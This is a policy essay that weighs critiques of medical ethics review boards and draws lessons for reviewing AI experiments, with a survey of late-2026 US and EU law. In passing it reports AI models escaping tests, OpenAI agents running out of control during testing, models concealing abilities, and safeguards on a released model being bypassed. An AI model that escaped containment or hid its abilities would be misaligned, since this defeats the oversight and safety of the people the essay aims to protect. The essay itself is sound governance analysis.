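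The board at Johns Hopkins had decided that the project did not need its review. In 2007, after a complaint, the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) ruled that this was a mistake because the researchers were testing an intervention on people. The project then stopped collecting data. After a public outcry, OHRP said in February 2008 that the hospitals could continue, and that the original study would probably have qualified for a quick review without individual consent. In *Pediatrics*, Whitney cites the halt as an example of regulation that could lead to deaths.

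The case does support the charge that research rules restrict harmless work, since washing hands endangers nobody. But it was the federal regulator that stopped the project, after the review board had let it go ahead. Boards at other hospitals could reasonably have concluded that exempting a study was risky for them, even if the study was safe for patients.

*Science Is the Thing* (Morris, Jussim and colleagues, 2025) collects newer complaints, mostly from its authors' own experience. One author wanted to test students who had been struck by lightning on a hike, but never got approval while they were on campus. Another wanted to be a subject in his own brain-scanning experiment, and the board asked how he would obtain consent from himself.

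Their remedy is the "Mudd Code", ten principles named after the auditorium where they first presented them. Boards would deliberate in public, sign their comments and finish within about three weeks. They would have to justify every demand by one of the Belmont Report's three principles: respect for persons, doing good and avoiding harm, and fairness. They would not review risks no greater than those of daily life, or reassess science that other experts had already reviewed. Every board would include someone to argue for the value of the research.

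These are mostly sensible rules for questionnaires, but the paper's stories can't show how often boards behave this way. The paper also notes that more than 15,000 volunteers let researchers deliberately infect them with diseases between 1980 and 2021, and that none died. This is reassuring about the experiments, but such trials normally go through ethics review, so their record could equally be evidence that the boards work.

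One experiment suggests why boards might expand their role. Levari and colleagues had mock boards judge proposals, then reduced the share that were unethical. According to Morris and colleagues, the reviewers kept rejecting about the same percentage, apparently by widening their idea of what was unethical. A real board that sees few dangerous studies might do the same, although it would also have regulations and past decisions to guide it.

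Federal rules explain only part of the expansion, because many universities chose to apply them to research that had no federal funding. The government has since revised the rules to exempt more kinds of low-risk study. Some questionnaires still need scrutiny, because a leaked answer about drug use or abuse could ruin someone's life.

### How little anyone has measured

US government policy has required some form of ethics review since 1966. In 1975, the sociologist Bradford Gray complained that nobody had properly evaluated it. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that neither of the two agencies that oversee boards had assessed how well the boards protect people.

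The agencies inspect boards, but they check whether a board followed the rules, such as having enough members present. From 2010 to 2021, OHRP inspected an average of seven boards a year, less than 1% of those it oversees. The FDA inspected an average of 133 a year and restricted the work of only eight in total. The agencies also lacked reliable figures for how many studies each board reviewed, because some organisations with several boards had reported their combined total for each one.

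According to GAO, it is hard to measure how well ethics boards protect participants because researchers have no validated measure of protection and a board is only one of several safeguards. A participant who stays healthy may have been protected by the board, the sponsor or the doctor, or may just have been lucky. GAO suggested auditing boards' meetings, surveying participants, and testing whether boards can find ethical problems planted in mock protocols.

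SACHRP (2023) advised the government on how to respond to GAO's recommendation. It described existing checks, such as inspections and accreditation, as proxies for effectiveness and called for better tools and research funding. GAO has since marked the recommendation as implemented because the agencies consulted experts, but the health department did not adopt a new way to measure effectiveness.

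This is a serious failing after so many years, but it doesn't show that boards are useless. Hunter cites a study of committees' letters to researchers, in which most of the problems the committees raised were minor. That is about the best available evidence of benefit, and someone still has to judge whether the committees were right.

### Why defenders would keep the boards

Defenders of ethics review point to past research abuses. In the Tuskegee study, doctors withheld penicillin from men with syphilis for nearly 30 years after it became the standard treatment, and stopped only after a news report in 1972. In 1963, researchers in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 elderly patients without telling them what the injections contained. The physician Henry Beecher published 22 examples of unethical research in 1966, many from leading institutions. Congress made review boards a condition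 of federal health research grants in 1974.

These abuses show that researchers' own consciences were not enough to protect people, but they don't show that committee review would be. A panel of experts examined the Tuskegee study in 1969 and let it continue. Newspapers, lawsuits and changing attitudes may also have made such experiments rarer since.

Another defence of ethics review is that it deters dangerous studies. A researcher who expects a board to reject a dangerous plan may never submit it, or may remove the worst parts first. The board's files would then contain only mild studies and trivial corrections, which is what critics find in them. This is plausible, but the files would look the same if review were useless, so they can't support the defence. Defenders would need to compare, for instance, similar studies that do and don't require review.

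Defenders also argue that people volunteer because they trust someone independent to check the research. Morris and colleagues agree that research could collapse without that trust. Pearce replies that trust depends more on honesty and openness than on caution, and that boards meeting in private do little to earn it. That is a good reason to publish boards' decisions, but most volunteers can't assess a drug's risks from published data and still need someone who can.

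### Do the critics' cases involve dangerous research?

The same kind of committee may review a questionnaire and a first-in-human trial, but the justification for the same delay is very different in the two cases. Most of the critics' evidence comes from research that is more like the questionnaire.

| Evidence | What researchers were studying | Danger to participants |
|---|---|---|
| The ISIS-2 estimate | Existing drugs for heart attacks | Serious, but doctors knew the drugs |
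| Decisions by 16 boards | Two ways of ventilating patients | Serious, but in very ill patients who needed ventilation anyway |
| Decisions at 43 clinics | Care at the clinics, by observation | Low |
| Approval costs of 38% | Hand hygiene in hospitals | Low |
| The Michigan dispute | A checklist to prevent infections | Very low |
| Recent cases in the Mudd Code paper | Mostly surveys, nerve tests and brain scans | Mostly low |

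None of these was a trial of a new drug in people, but the Mudd Code paper includes two historical experiments that were the first of their kind. In 1929, Werner Forssmann pushed a tube through a vein into his own heart, and in 1983 Henry Wagner had his brain scanned with a radioactive tracer that his team had just tried on a baboon. Both men understood the risk and took it themselves, unlike an ordinary volunteer. Both survived, but Daniel Carrión, a Peruvian medical student, died in 1885 after infecting himself with the disease he was studying.

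Pearce does discuss new drugs, but much of his evidence concerns regulators' decisions about marketing, not review boards. For example, he cites Sam Peltzman's 1973 finding that a US law requiring companies to prove to the FDA that their drugs work had slowed the arrival of new drugs without making them measurably safer.

The board also accounts for little of the delay in a first-in-human trial. If a drug takes nine years to get from its first human dose to a marketing application, 77 days of review adds about 2% to that time. Three such waits, one for each phase, would add 7%.

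The risk to volunteers in these trials is usually low too. Emanuel and colleagues (2015) found 34 serious adverse events and no deaths among 11,028 participants in 394 phase 1 trials of non-cancer drugs at Pfizer. Critics could conclude that review is unnecessary, while defenders could credit review, along with low starting doses and close monitoring, for the low risk.

Boards' failures in dangerous trials suggest a different problem from the usual complaints. Ethics committees approved the London trial of TGN1412, the Rennes trial and the gene transfer trial that killed Jesse Gelsinger. In London, the reviewers missed a scientific problem with the dose. The Mudd Code's rule against reassessing science would make such a mistake more likely, unless the earlier reviewers had looked specifically for dangers to participants.

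### Blame for harm, but not for delay

In 2001, Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, died after inhaling the drug hexamethonium in an asthma experiment that Johns Hopkins University's review board had approved for the university. Federal officials responded by suspending almost all federally funded research on people there, but a board faces no comparable penalty for delaying a useful treatment by six months.

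Critics think boards are overcautious because people know who died in an experiment and who approved it, but even families usually can't tell which patients would have lived if a trial had finished sooner. Undark (2024) describes a partial exception in Seliger, a man with terminal cancer who hoped to join a trial and wrote publicly about his frustration with delays.

Suppose a board counts every expected death in a study at full value, but counts the lives the study would save at only a tenth. If a study were expected to cause one death and save five lives, the board would weigh a benefit of 0.5 against a harm of 1 and reject it. Intelligent and kind board members could still do this, because other people blame them more for deaths in a study than for deaths the study would have prevented.

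Boards also have financial incentives to approve studies, and they rarely reject one outright. The incentive argument therefore better explains extra forms and repeated revisions, which protect a board from blame without stopping the research. But ordinary bureaucratic habit could produce the same paperwork.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by looking at how boards respond to a widely reported death. If fear of blame drives them, boards at other universities should become slower and stricter even with studies that carry no similar risk. If they become stricter only with studies that carry a similar risk, they are probably learning from the accident.

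Researchers could test review more directly by giving boards disguised versions of the London and Rennes protocols, as they stood before the trials, mixed with protocols that proved safe. Boards that fear blame should flag most of the dangerous protocols and many of the safe ones. If they approved the dangerous ones and spent their time correcting consent forms, the problem would be more a lack of expertise than too much caution. Counting injuries wouldn't work as well, because serious harm is so rare. If it affected 0.3% of volunteers with review and 0.6% without, researchers would need about 8,000 volunteers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

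## What the critiques of ethics review imply for reviewing AI experiments

Most of the delay that critics of review boards describe falls on low-risk research. Medical regulators have tried to reduce this delay by exempting some studies, letting a single reviewer decide on others, using one board for studies at many sites, setting deadlines, and replacing approval with notification. An AI regime could copy all of these measures, but researchers have mostly measured whether they save time, not whether they keep people safe.

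### Exemptions, quick reviews and single boards

US rules exempt several kinds of low-risk study, including most anonymous surveys. Other studies qualify for "expedited" review if they pose no more than minimal risk and use methods on a published list, such as drawing small amounts of blood. The board's chair or another experienced member can then approve the study or ask for changes alone, but only the full board can reject it. Under the same rule, a single reviewer could quickly approve a routine AI experiment but would need the full board to block a useful one.

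These categories save time only if people apply them consistently. In the Veterans Affairs study, one clinic exempted a project that another rejected as too risky. Reviewers disagree partly because "minimal risk" is a matter of judgement. A list of exempt AI experiments should rely instead on facts that someone can check, such as whether the machine has a network connection.

Researchers also have to go back to the board when they change an approved study. Morris and colleagues complain that this applies to even the smallest changes. In 2020, one of them had to apply to Yale's board because his centre had replaced a brain scanner. An AI developer may change its software several times a day, so its board should review only changes that give a model new abilities or wider access.

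For studies at many sites, one central board can replace dozens of local ones. The National Cancer Institute, a US research funder, set up a central board in 2001. Todd Wagner and colleagues (2010) found that sites using it got decisions about 34 days sooner than sites using their own boards, and spent about six fewer staff hours on each review. But the central board cost about $55,000 a month more than it saved. The researchers did not compare the quality of the reviews because there was no standard definition of quality.

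The AI counterpart would be one board's decision on a test that a developer and several outside evaluators run together. This would save time, but there would be no second committee to catch the board's mistakes. The developer also shouldn't choose the board, because a developer could look for a lenient one.

### What a deadline leaves out

The FDA's thirty-day limit on reviewing a first human trial is binding, because the trial can go ahead if the agency does not object in time. But the limit covers only the last part of the process. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said in April 2026 that an average of about 380 days passed between a company's first request for the agency's advice and permission to start, compared with 220 in China. The thirty days are about 8% of the American total.

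The Reagan-Udall Foundation reports that the safety studies needed before a trial usually take companies 12 to 18 months. Participants at its roundtable, which an industry group funded, said that companies send more data than the rules require because they fear a clinical hold, and that reviewers rarely tell them to send less. An AI board could likewise answer every application within thirty days but expect a year of tests beforehand. To prevent long delays, a law would have to limit both the evidence the board could ask for and the time it could take to review it.

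Some hospitals also refuse to begin a trial until the FDA confirms in writing that it can proceed, and investors ask companies why they have no letter. The roundtable wanted the FDA to send a written notice every time, and suggested 14-day reviews for some well-understood kinds of drug.

### Notification in Australia

Australia lets most sponsors skip the regulator's review. They notify the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) before using an unapproved drug in a trial, but the agency doesn't evaluate any trial data at that point, according to the TGA's *Clinical trials*. An ethics committee judges both the science and the ethics, and the trial can't start without its approval.

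Sponsors can choose a separate scheme in which the TGA evaluates the product's quality and safety before approving its use. The scheme is compulsory only for the highest-risk class of biological products, with exceptions, for example if a comparable foreign regulator has approved a similar trial. By April 2024, the TGA had evaluated fewer than ten applications under the scheme, according to its *Clinical Trial Approval (CTA) Scheme* (2024).

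Notification is popular with companies. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer*, which describes the US government's plan to speed up trials, reports that Australian trials can begin in fewer than 70 days. According to the Reagan-Udall Foundation, the number of phase 1 cancer trials starting in Australia each year rose from 18 in 2012 to 75 in 2022, and small North American companies sponsored most of them. Notification may not explain all of the growth, because Australia also refunds more than 40% of many small companies' research spending.

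None of these figures shows whether volunteers are as safe as they would be if the regulator reviewed every trial. The scheme depends on ethics committees, but the TGA's inspectors visit trial sites and do not inspect the committees, according to the TGA's *Clinical trials and good clinical practice GCP* (2026). Britain's more cautious notification scheme, introduced in 2023, covers only lower-risk trials in later phases, so a drug's first human trial still gets a full review.

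Australia can let trials start without the regulator's approval because an ethics committee can still refuse them. If a government copied only the notification for AI, it would learn that an experiment was about to start, but the developer would still decide whether to run it.

### The American proposals

American officials want a faster system partly because they fear that early trials are moving abroad. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's June 2026 report says that Chinese companies' share of new trials worldwide rose from 1% in 2009 to 32% in 2025. But those companies ran 88% of their trials only in China, which suggests that much of the increase came from the growth of China's own industry. The rise in North American companies' trials in Australia is better evidence that slow procedures drive research away.

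In its 2027 budget request, the FDA asks Congress for a "Clinical Trial Notification Pathway". Despite its name, the proposal differs from Australia's scheme. It would create an optional, faster application for some phase 1 trials, in which companies could rely on existing data and validated alternatives to animal tests. The FDA does not say that it would stop reviewing these trials. BioCentury's *FDA proposing pathway to cut time to first-in-human trials* (2026) observes that other countries have shortened their timelines, whereas this proposal would change the evidence companies need. It adds that the proposal could take years to implement.

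A House committee has suggested a pilot closer to the Australian scheme, according to The FDA Group's *House Appropriators Tell FDA to Accelerate its IND Sign-Off*. Review boards at academic medical centres would assess lower-risk applications with outside support, in place of full FDA clearance.

In September 2026, the FDA (2026) opened a smaller pilot under its existing powers. Each drug company works with a research institution that advises on its application, and the FDA reviews parts of the application as they are ready. The agency can still block the trial. It planned to choose eight to ten pairs of companies and institutions by December 18, according to Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications*.

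The pilot's results may be hard to interpret. The FDA is comparing applicants with one another instead of using a fixed standard, according to National Law Review's *FDA Opens Applications for New Pilot to Shorten Drug Approval Times*, so it may choose companies that would have moved quickly anyway. Ten small trials also can't show whether a faster process causes more injuries.

Reviewing an application in parts would suit AI well because a developer can write its containment plan, monitoring arrangements and stopping rules before it finishes training a model. A board could review those early and leave only the model's test results for the end.

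### A cheap test for AI experiments

The Reagan-Udall roundtable sketched a grid that sorts drug trials by their participants, from healthy volunteers to patients with a fatal disease, and by the drug, from familiar kinds to those with known signs of severe reactions. A familiar drug gets a light review, while a worrying one in healthy volunteers needs case-by-case judgement. Every drug gets a light review if the patients have a fatal disease and no good treatment, because waiting is dangerous for them. Bystanders to an AI experiment usually have no such reason to accept a lighter review.

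An AI grid could rank the model's abilities on one axis and what it can access on the other. Regulators have often used computing power instead because it is easy to count. Each measure, used alone, leads to different mistakes.

| Measure | Harmless experiments it would flag | Dangerous experiments it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | A large, well-secured run in which the model only predicts text | A smaller model that specialises in hacking, or an existing model with new tools |
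| Measured capability | A very capable model solving mathematics problems on an isolated machine | A model with an ability that nobody tested for, or that it concealed |
| Access to the outside world | A weak model that looks up the weather | A model in a test environment that only appears to be sealed |

Access is the best criterion to start with, because it is easy to check and determines whether an experiment can harm a bystander directly. But developers can be wrong about access. Before OpenAI's breach of September 2026, staff who didn't know about the faulty setting would have described the training run as isolated. Reviewers should want more proof of isolation for more capable models. Computing power is most useful as a criterion for new, untested models, where a very large training run is a reason to assume dangerous abilities until tests show otherwise.

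Together, these measures could divide experiments into three groups:

- Experiments with weak models, or with well-understood models on isolated machines, would need only a record.
- Variations on an approved experiment would go to one reviewer, who would answer within days.
- The full board would review any experiment that gave a highly capable model a possible route to outside systems, or that relied on a new kind of containment for such a model.

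Suppose a developer runs 10,000 experiments a year, ten of which could seriously harm outsiders. A screening test catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The board would receive about 509 applications, fewer than 2% of them dangerous, and one dangerous experiment would go ahead without review. Randomly auditing a quarter of the unflagged experiments would add almost 2,400 cases and have only a one-in-four chance of finding the dangerous one. Audits are therefore better at discouraging false answers on the screening test than at finding rare dangers. When the possible harm is very large, it is safer to flag too many experiments than too few.

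Software could do much of the sorting. It can detect when a research job requests a network connection and refuse to start it without an approval number. OpenAI's Control Room already does something similar.

### Would review delay the research that makes AI safer?

Critics could argue that an AI board would repeat the faults of medical boards, and that its delays would do more harm. Ethics review adds little to the years that a drug spends in trials. But if a developer replaces its best model every four months, a 77-day review like those in New South Wales would take up nearly two-thirds of the time before a model is replaced. Researchers might then learn mostly about the faults of models that had already been superseded.

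Review could hinder safety research most. Researchers who study deception create situations in which a model might lie, and those who measure dangerous abilities remove a model's refusals and give it hacking tools. Others train a model to misbehave to see whether monitoring detects it. These experiments sound more alarming than training a model to write better code, so a cautious board might delay them longer. Universities and small nonprofits would also find the paperwork harder to manage than large companies would. If a company needed permission to test a more capable model for deception but not to train it, the rules could make everyone less safe.

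Exempting all safety research would go too far, because the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened during a test of dangerous abilities. An experiment's set-up is a better guide to how much review it needs than its purpose. Many deception tests can run on isolated machines and would need little or no review. For riskier work, the board could approve a test environment once and let researchers use it for many experiments within agreed limits. Some delay would remain, because a much more capable model would need a new check that the environment could contain it.

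Supporters of an AI board could argue instead that leaning toward refusal is a reasonable precaution, especially since developers have reasons to lean toward going ahead. A medical board that gives too much weight to deaths in a study may increase deaths overall, because the deaths it prevents and the deaths it causes can be similar in number. By contrast, an AI accident might kill millions of people or create an irreversible situation, while a developer that waited could usually run the experiment later.

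Delay can also do irreversible harm, because patients may die waiting for a treatment. If a board stops a careful company, a careless one may run the same experiment. Refusing a safety test might also leave people unaware of a danger that already exists.

Better monitoring would reduce the need for caution in some experiments. In RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk*, two doctors argue that the FDA leans toward refusal because review before sale can seem like its only real chance to decide. Both have ties to a medical AI company whose petition the agency had rejected. They would combine this review with monitoring after sale. That makes sense for a model whose mistakes are small and visible, but monitoring can't replace prior review if the first serious mistake could be catastrophic.

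Both sides could accept that dangerous experiments deserve careful review and harmless ones don't. They disagree about the probability, *p*, that reviewing an experiment would prevent a vast harm. Review is worthwhile if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *L* is the size of the harm and *C* is the full cost of the review, including delay. If the harm would be $13 trillion, the figure used earlier for a million deaths, and the review costs $10 million, *p* has to be more than about 1 in 1.3 million.

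Supporters may find that easy to believe about a highly capable model that might be able to reach the internet. Critics can reply that it is implausible for most experiments, and that nobody has shown how much harm review boards prevent. The formula can also justify reviewing almost anything if someone imagines a large enough disaster, so a board should first have to identify a plausible way the harm could happen.

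The incidents of 2026 settle only part of this disagreement. Models escaped from tests, but the known damage was limited, and nobody knows how often an escape would lead to a disaster. Good screening would narrow the disagreement by sending fewer harmless experiments to the board. In the example above, it raises the dangerous share of the board's cases from 0.1% to nearly 2%.

### How to build the board

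The critiques support a board with a short, written list of the experiments it reviews. The board should have to justify keeping each kind on the list, since familiar work can stay under review out of habit. The US gene transfer committee lost its role in reviewing protocols once other bodies could do the job. An AI board could move a familiar kind of experiment to the quick track after many uneventful reviews, and move it back after an accident.

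Deadlines for reviewing AI experiments should be binding. The TGA has a non-binding target of 50 days for trials that need its approval, and has found it difficult to meet, partly because the products are complex and the applications vary in quality. If an AI board missed the deadline for a quick review, the experiment could go ahead. The same rule would be reckless for the most dangerous experiments, because an overloaded board could let them through by accident. If the board missed the deadline for one of those, the case should pass to a senior panel with its own short deadline, and the experiment should wait for the panel's decision.

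The board should also explain its decisions in writing. US boards must already give reasons when they reject a study, but they more often demand changes. The Reagan-Udall roundtable wanted every clinical hold to identify the problem, the rule behind it and a way to fix it. One participant described a trial in children where the FDA insisted on a higher starting dose than the company proposed. Later groups had reversible toxic reactions, and the programme then spent nearly a year on hold. A regulator can therefore err by demanding too much exposure or too little, and should have to justify either demand.

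An AI review board could help other researchers by publishing its reasons for rejecting an experiment, after removing details that would help an attacker. The FDA wants clearer authority to disclose why it declined to approve a drug for sale, so that other companies can avoid the same faults.

Developers should be able to appeal a decision to people who took no part in it, while the experiment stays on hold. The FDA has proposed replacing formal hearings on rejected drugs with a faster appeal process. An AI board would also need to let outside assessors challenge approvals that seem dangerous, because if only developers could appeal, every successful appeal would make the board more lenient.

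Finally, the board should publish measures of its performance, including how long its reviews take (with separate figures for safety research), how many deadlines it misses and how often appeals succeed. Speed alone would be a poor measure, because a board could be fast by approving every application. An outside body could also test the board with disguised applications, as with the London and Rennes protocols, and publish the results.

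## Who could legally require the review

A board can set deadlines and hear appeals only if developers must submit their experiments to it. In American medicine, that duty comes from conditions the government attaches to research money and from a statute on drugs and devices.

### Grants and shipments

A university that wants a federal health grant promises in writing to follow the rules on review boards, and the government can cut off the money if the university breaks that promise. The government can't enforce review this way when investors pay for a training run. Officials could put similar conditions into federal contracts with AI companies, but a company could turn down the contract and run the experiment anyway.

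The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 applies even to privately funded drug trials. It bars companies from shipping a new drug across state lines without approval. Sponsors usually have to ship a drug to test it, so the law lets the FDA exempt drugs under study. Sponsors request this exemption by filing an investigational new drug application. A similar exemption exists for medical devices. Some AI products count as devices because their makers intend them to diagnose or treat disease, but a general-purpose model in training isn't intended for that. No comparable statute bans running or moving an unapproved AI model, so its developer needs no exemption.

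Congress could require the review under its power to regulate interstate commerce. States could also require it for AI experiments in laboratories within their borders, unless Congress overrode them. Maryland already applies the federal rules on human research to every study of people in the state, whoever pays for it.

### Would approval be censorship?

The legal scholar Philip Hamburger argues that review boards violate the First Amendment even in the research they already cover. In "The New Censorship" (2004), he compares them to the licensers who decided what printers could publish in 17th-century England. A researcher who wants to interview strangers may need a committee's permission, while a journalist asking the same questions needs none. Hamburger adds that making review a condition of a grant doesn't solve the problem, because the government may not use money to make people give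 up a constitutional right.

Defenders can reply that injecting a drug is conduct, even if the researcher hopes to publish the results, and that universities accept the grants voluntarily. Courts have not adopted Hamburger's view. His argument is much stronger for interviews than for dangerous experiments, and a training run in which a model operates other computers is more like an injection than an interview.

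AI developers have a different free-speech argument, because people write software and models produce text. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how this argument would apply to classifying research and approving products. Mark and Scher work for organisations concerned with AI risk and consider both policies sound.

Classifying AI research would mean forbidding scientists to publish it. This is a "classic" prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, and courts presume such bans unconstitutional. Since the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government has had to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a judge blocked a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for blocking publication because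 of a speculative risk, even an existential one.

Requiring approval to train or release a model is easier to defend. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training code, which engineers read and discuss, but not a model's weights, which instruct a machine. Even if a court treated approval as a restraint on speech, the regime could survive with four safeguards:

- clear standards for approval and refusal
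- prompt decisions
- a right to go to court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

A board with deadlines, written reasons and appeals would already have much of this. The fourth safeguard is harder to combine with a safety case, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. A board could still demand the safety case, but if it refused an experiment, the government might have to defend the refusal in court with its own evidence.

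Critics can reply that safety tests mostly evaluate text, and that training a model to pass them may also change the political opinions it expresses. If a court agreed that the rules regulated content, they would have to be narrow and serve a compelling government interest. Mark and Scher point to a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups even peaceful skills. The government did not have to prove that the groups in the case were about to attack the United States. But the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, so this is only a prediction of how courts would rule.

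They see administrative law as the main obstacle to approval. Courts expect Congress to authorise an agency explicitly before the agency decides questions of great national importance, and writing the rules could take longer than developing a new model.

Reviewing experiments has a legal advantage over both policies because a board can judge a model's network access and permissions without judging anything the model writes. Review would lose that advantage if the board also refused experiments whose published results might help criminals. US pathogen policy can consider that danger because it governs what the government pays for. Refusing a private company's experiment for that reason would look much more like classification.

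### What the law requires in late 2026

The following measures give outsiders information, a chance to inspect, or a way to stop a model that is already in use, but none of them requires approval before an AI experiment.

| Measure | Main requirement or power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure of safety plans and incidents | Enacted; New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
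| US executive order of June 2 | Government access to a model before wider release | Voluntary |
| White House accord | Checks by outside auditors | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Checks by licensed auditors | Bill in the House |
| EU AI Act | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | In force |
| US export controls | Ban on access by foreign nationals | The government used them on a model in June |

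The state laws rely mainly on disclosure. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from an American advocacy group, points out that these laws don't guarantee that a developer's safety framework is adequate. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, but the developer can reduce the risk of a fine by promising less.

Outside checks are mostly voluntary. Under the June executive order, the government can examine a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency runs the classified tests.

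President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and ensures that they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
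4. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The first layer covers training, which most critics of the state laws would welcome, but the accord sets no common testing method and creates no government auditor. Companies have promised to follow the accord, but it is not legally binding.

The FRONTIER Act would make some of these checks compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. Developers would have to write plans for managing severe risks and submit to review by independent organisations (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A new official in the Commerce Department would license those organisations and have 180 days to write minimum requirements for the plans (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*,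 2026).

Federal law could also prevent states from going further. Saxena reports that a wider draft by the same two members would, for three years, override state laws on how developers build models, including what happens before deployment. That would clearly include a state law requiring review of experiments. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by December Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and that she might proceed without Obernolte. The Democrats' victories in the November elections make stricter rules more likely, but neither version of the bill would make developers wait for permission.

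### Powers to block

The European Union has the clearest written power to stop a model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model that is on the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed 10²⁵ operations, and it may learn this before training begins. This gives the Commission early warning but no right to forbid the training run.

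The US government showed in June that it could block a model without any AI statute. Within three days of Anthropic's release of Fable 5, Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around its safeguards against hacking. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, reportedly giving it as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities quickly enough, so it suspended Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for everyone. It restored global access to Fable 5 on July 1, after privately agreeing with the department to report malicious activity and coordinate on future models.

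Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that this amounted to an arbitrary licensing regime that acted after release and without agreed thresholds. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities. In July, CNBC's sources said officials had begun to decide which organisations could use new models, but a White House official denied that the White House approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). ARI goes further, saying the administration is regularly preventing releases. If so, American developers may in practice need permission under criteria they can't read, but to release models rather than to experiment on them.

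The June order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so a similar order could disrupt an experiment inside a company. Officials would have to know about the experiment first.

ARI proposes a more orderly emergency power. Senior officials could immediately halt development, internal use or release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This would satisfy many of the objections to the Fable 5 order, but if an experiment goes wrong within hours, the government may not have that evidence until the harm is already occurring.

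### California sues OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under laws not written for AI. Bonta alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled the public about its precautions. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. No court has tested the allegations (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

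California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation and a court order for monitoring and secure testing, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If the court counted only the 80 incidents, the penalties would total $200,000, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. But courts can count violations in ways that produce a much larger sum, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

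The court order could matter more than the money because it would be the closest thing to a binding American rule on how a company runs its AI experiments. But it would bind only OpenAI and come long after the experiment that prompted it. The claim about misleading statements could also make voluntary promises enforceable, though some companies might respond by making fewer promises.

### Finding an unreported training run

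A law requiring approval would give some developers a reason to hide experiments. The largest training runs are hard to hide, partly because only a few companies can make the chips they need. Belfield suggests that the owners of large data centres send auditors regular, anonymised reports of how customers use the chips. Auditors could check these reports by sending mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an unreported run would respond late, which would show the auditor that it was in use but not what it was computing. Inspectors could then visit to check that nobody had tampered with the chips, and governments could stop a developer that broke the rules from buying more chips.

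Belfield acknowledges that this works less well if developers learn to train powerful models with fewer chips or across many sites. It would also miss many of the experiments that most need review. A dangerous-capability test uses a model that already exists, and a few hundred agents trying to break into a network could look like ordinary customers. To find such a test, a government would need access to the developer's records, or a report from an employee or a victim.

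Even large quantities of chips can escape notice. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, allegedly helped supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that American officials investigated it for months before referring the case to the Justice Department in late 2025, and did not put it on a trade blacklist until November 2026.

### Would the work move abroad?

Some early drug trials have moved to Australia, where they can start sooner, so critics could expect AI experiments to move too. There is no direct evidence yet that they would, since none of these governments requires approval. Moving a whole company would be expensive, because its staff, investors and data centres are hard to replace. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of the American total, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California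 sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

But a developer could move an experiment without moving the company, by renting computers in another country. Chinese developers have similarly got round American chip controls by using restricted chips in overseas data centres. In November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to address this loophole, according to Lau and colleagues. A law on AI experiments should therefore cover every experiment a company or its subsidiaries run, wherever the computers are.

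Governments can also make access to their markets conditional on following their rules. The EU AI Act applies to models sold in Europe even if the developer trained them elsewhere. That would give a developer based in a country with looser rules a reason to follow European rules on release, but no reason to seek review of an experiment on a model it never intended to sell there.

Belfield proposes an agreement under which only countries with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips. A small country would then gain little by offering developers weaker rules. The agreement would have much less influence over a country that could make its own chips or had already stockpiled enough.

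## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident as a test of the model

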